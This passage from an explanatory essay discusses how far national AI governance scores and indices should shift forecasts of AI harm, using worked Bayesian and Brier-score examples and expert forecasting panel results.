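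Forecasts need similar detail about independent evaluation. An institute that can test a model before release and publish the results without the developer's permission is a stronger reason to lower a risk estimate than one that only holds conferences. Both might receive the maximum score in an index that counts institutes.

Some components are already available separately, such as the tiers in the World Internet Conference assessment. But that assessment leaves out military AI, which the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers one of the likelier causes of a major harm event, so a forecaster who needs to cover that risk must use another source.

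Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether Belmar would contain a serious AI failure in a hospital within a week. Imagine that past records show 30% of such failures were contained that quickly. Of the countries that succeeded, 60% had run a practice exercise in the previous two years, compared with 30% of those that failed. An exercise is thus twice as common among the successes, which doubles the odds:

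$$\frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 2 \approx 0.86, \quad \text{or a probability of } 46\%$$

If Belmar also has a regulator with the power to shut systems down, and such regulators are 1.5 times as common among the successes, multiplying again would raise the probability to 56%. But countries that run exercises probably tend to have strong regulators too. The two facts overlap, so the right figure is likely between 46% and 56%. Multiplying again for each additional overlapping component would exaggerate the result further.

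### How far to trust an untested link

These ratios are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for most AI governance measures. A forecaster who suspects a score is informative has to decide how far to move from the base rate.

Return to the example with a base rate of 20%. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the score splits countries into groups with rates of 12% and 28%, and an even chance that it has no link with the outcome. There are three obvious options:

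| Forecasts for high- and low-scoring countries | Brier score if the link is real | Brier score if there is no link | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 20% (ignore the score) | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.1600 |
| 12% and 28% (trust it fully) | 0.1536 | 0.1664 | 0.1600 |
| 16% and 24% (trust it by half) | 0.1552 | 0.1616 | 0.1584 |

On average, trusting the score fully is no better than ignoring it. Moving the forecast halfway works best, but the gain is only 1%. If the forecaster also thinks the link might run the other way, as it could for recorded incidents, the best forecasts are even closer to 20%.

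A forecaster who correctly judges that a governance score matters, and in which direction, can still lose accuracy by overestimating its effect. If the true rates are 12% and 28% but the forecaster predicts 4% and 36%, the Brier score is 0.160, the same as without any governance data. More extreme forecasts are less accurate than ignoring the governance score.

Forecasts of a quantity need a wider range rather than a smaller adjustment. Suppose a forecaster expects Belmar to have 40 recorded incidents next year and thinks the figure could be off by a factor of two, giving a range of 20 to 80. Belmar then passes a law that requires companies to report incidents. The law might halve the count by preventing harm or double it by revealing more. If the two sources of uncertainty are independent, they combine to a factor of

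$$2^{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}} \approx 2.7$$

The range becomes roughly 15 to 107. The law makes the forecast less certain but leaves the central estimate unchanged. A forecaster who lowered the estimate because Belmar's governance score had risen would be claiming to know which effect was stronger.

### What AI forecasting projects ask

Forecasting projects already include questions about AI harm and AI rules, but they rarely connect the two. The largest body of relevant forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project.

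In a round held in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about several outcomes that bear on governance:

| Question | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| Will an AI-driven event kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050? | 62% |
| Will the US, the UK or the EU restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030? | 50% |
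| If AI progress is rapid, will at least four of the ten largest economies be authoritarian by 2040, up from two? | About 25% |
| How much will cybercrime losses reported to the FBI be in 2031? | $46 billion if progress is slow, $70 billion if rapid |

The question about authoritarian countries uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index as the outcome to forecast rather than as a predictor. The project's published highlights compare forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, not for strong and weak governance. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes another round, which asked about research, company valuations and hiring.

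These forecasts vary a lot between people. The median superforecaster gave the major harm event a 70% chance, while the public gave it 35%. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. Stanford HAI reports that the public agreed with the experts on only 9% of forecasts about AI capabilities. A governance score that moved an estimate by four percentage points would matter much less than the choice of whom to ask.

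In 2023, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asked whether a country that was not a democracy would have a frontier AI lab before 2026. Forecasters gave this an 85% chance, and the question resolved as "yes" within months. It came close to combining national institutions with AI risk, but it linked a type of government only to the presence of a developer, not to any harm.

Other forecasting questions are only about rules. The page *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* quotes a Metaculus question for 2026 under which new requirements such as risk assessments and incident reporting would count. In late 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 1% consensus probability that the US would pass substantive AI legislation before 2026. Forecasts like these can help predict next year's governance scores, but they cannot show whether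 higher scores mean less harm.

*AI Amplified Democratic Backsliding* builds governance into a measure of AI risk. It combines AI capability with democracy indicators, so that an authoritarian state gets a larger penalty than a democracy with the same level of AI. This choice was based on case studies, which suggested that even weak AI is dangerous where power is already concentrated. That is plausible, but the index builds in this link without testing it. The index also leaves out any indicator for which a country has no data, so a country's position can depend on which data exist.

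Searches in late 2026 found no forecasting question that compared later harm in countries with high and low governance scores. A platform could fairly easily write one by dividing countries according to whether an independent body reviews police use of face recognition, then asking, for each country, whether a court will find by the end of 2032 that police wrongly arrested someone based on a face match. The answers would test whether this component of the scores predicts harm, and the forecasts would show whether forecasters already take it into account.

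If the true rates were 12% and 28%, such a test would need about 190 countries to detect the difference four times out of five. Comparing the Brier scores of forecasts made with and without the component is less sensitive and would need about 750 outcomes. A platform would have to combine several years or several kinds of harm to reach that number.

### Whether a weak score is better than none

The best argument for using weak indicators is that the alternative is often a vague impression. Friedman's *Value of Precision* describes how the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. They privately thought the invaders had about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but wrote only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this as encouragement. A forecaster who calls a country's AI governance "fairly strong" invites the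 same misunderstanding. If the forecaster gives an explicit probability instead, such as 16%, others can question it and later score it.

Weak indicators can also be useful in combination, as the task force's four facts were. *A Probabilistic Measure of State Fragility* (Margalef, 2026) estimates the chance of state failure in 160 countries and finds that political and institutional factors are the main predictors. Anyone can check these probabilities against later events, but not an AI index score such as 75 out of 100 for Norway, because the score isn't a prediction about harm.

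The case against using these scores is that a precise-looking number encourages people to trust it too much. The Global Index on Responsible AI gives scores to two decimal places, but its report and press release differ by more than half a point on Norway's score. The decimal places don't indicate how accurate a forecast based on the scores would be. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) documents overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, who are the kind of people who might use such a ranking. It also discusses the opposite worry, that professional caution makes officials underconfident and causes them to miss opportunities.

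A score can also lead forecasters to count the same information twice. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of Norway's risk because of its courts and free press may lower it again because of its ranking, which partly reflects both.

How much governance scores should change a forecast depends on the outcome being forecast. For a government's own use of AI in policing or welfare, there are good reasons to expect some link, so a modest adjustment based on the relevant components of an index is better than ignoring them. For recorded incidents, the direction of the link is too uncertain to justify changing the forecast much. A national ranking should barely change a forecast of global catastrophe, however precise the scores look.
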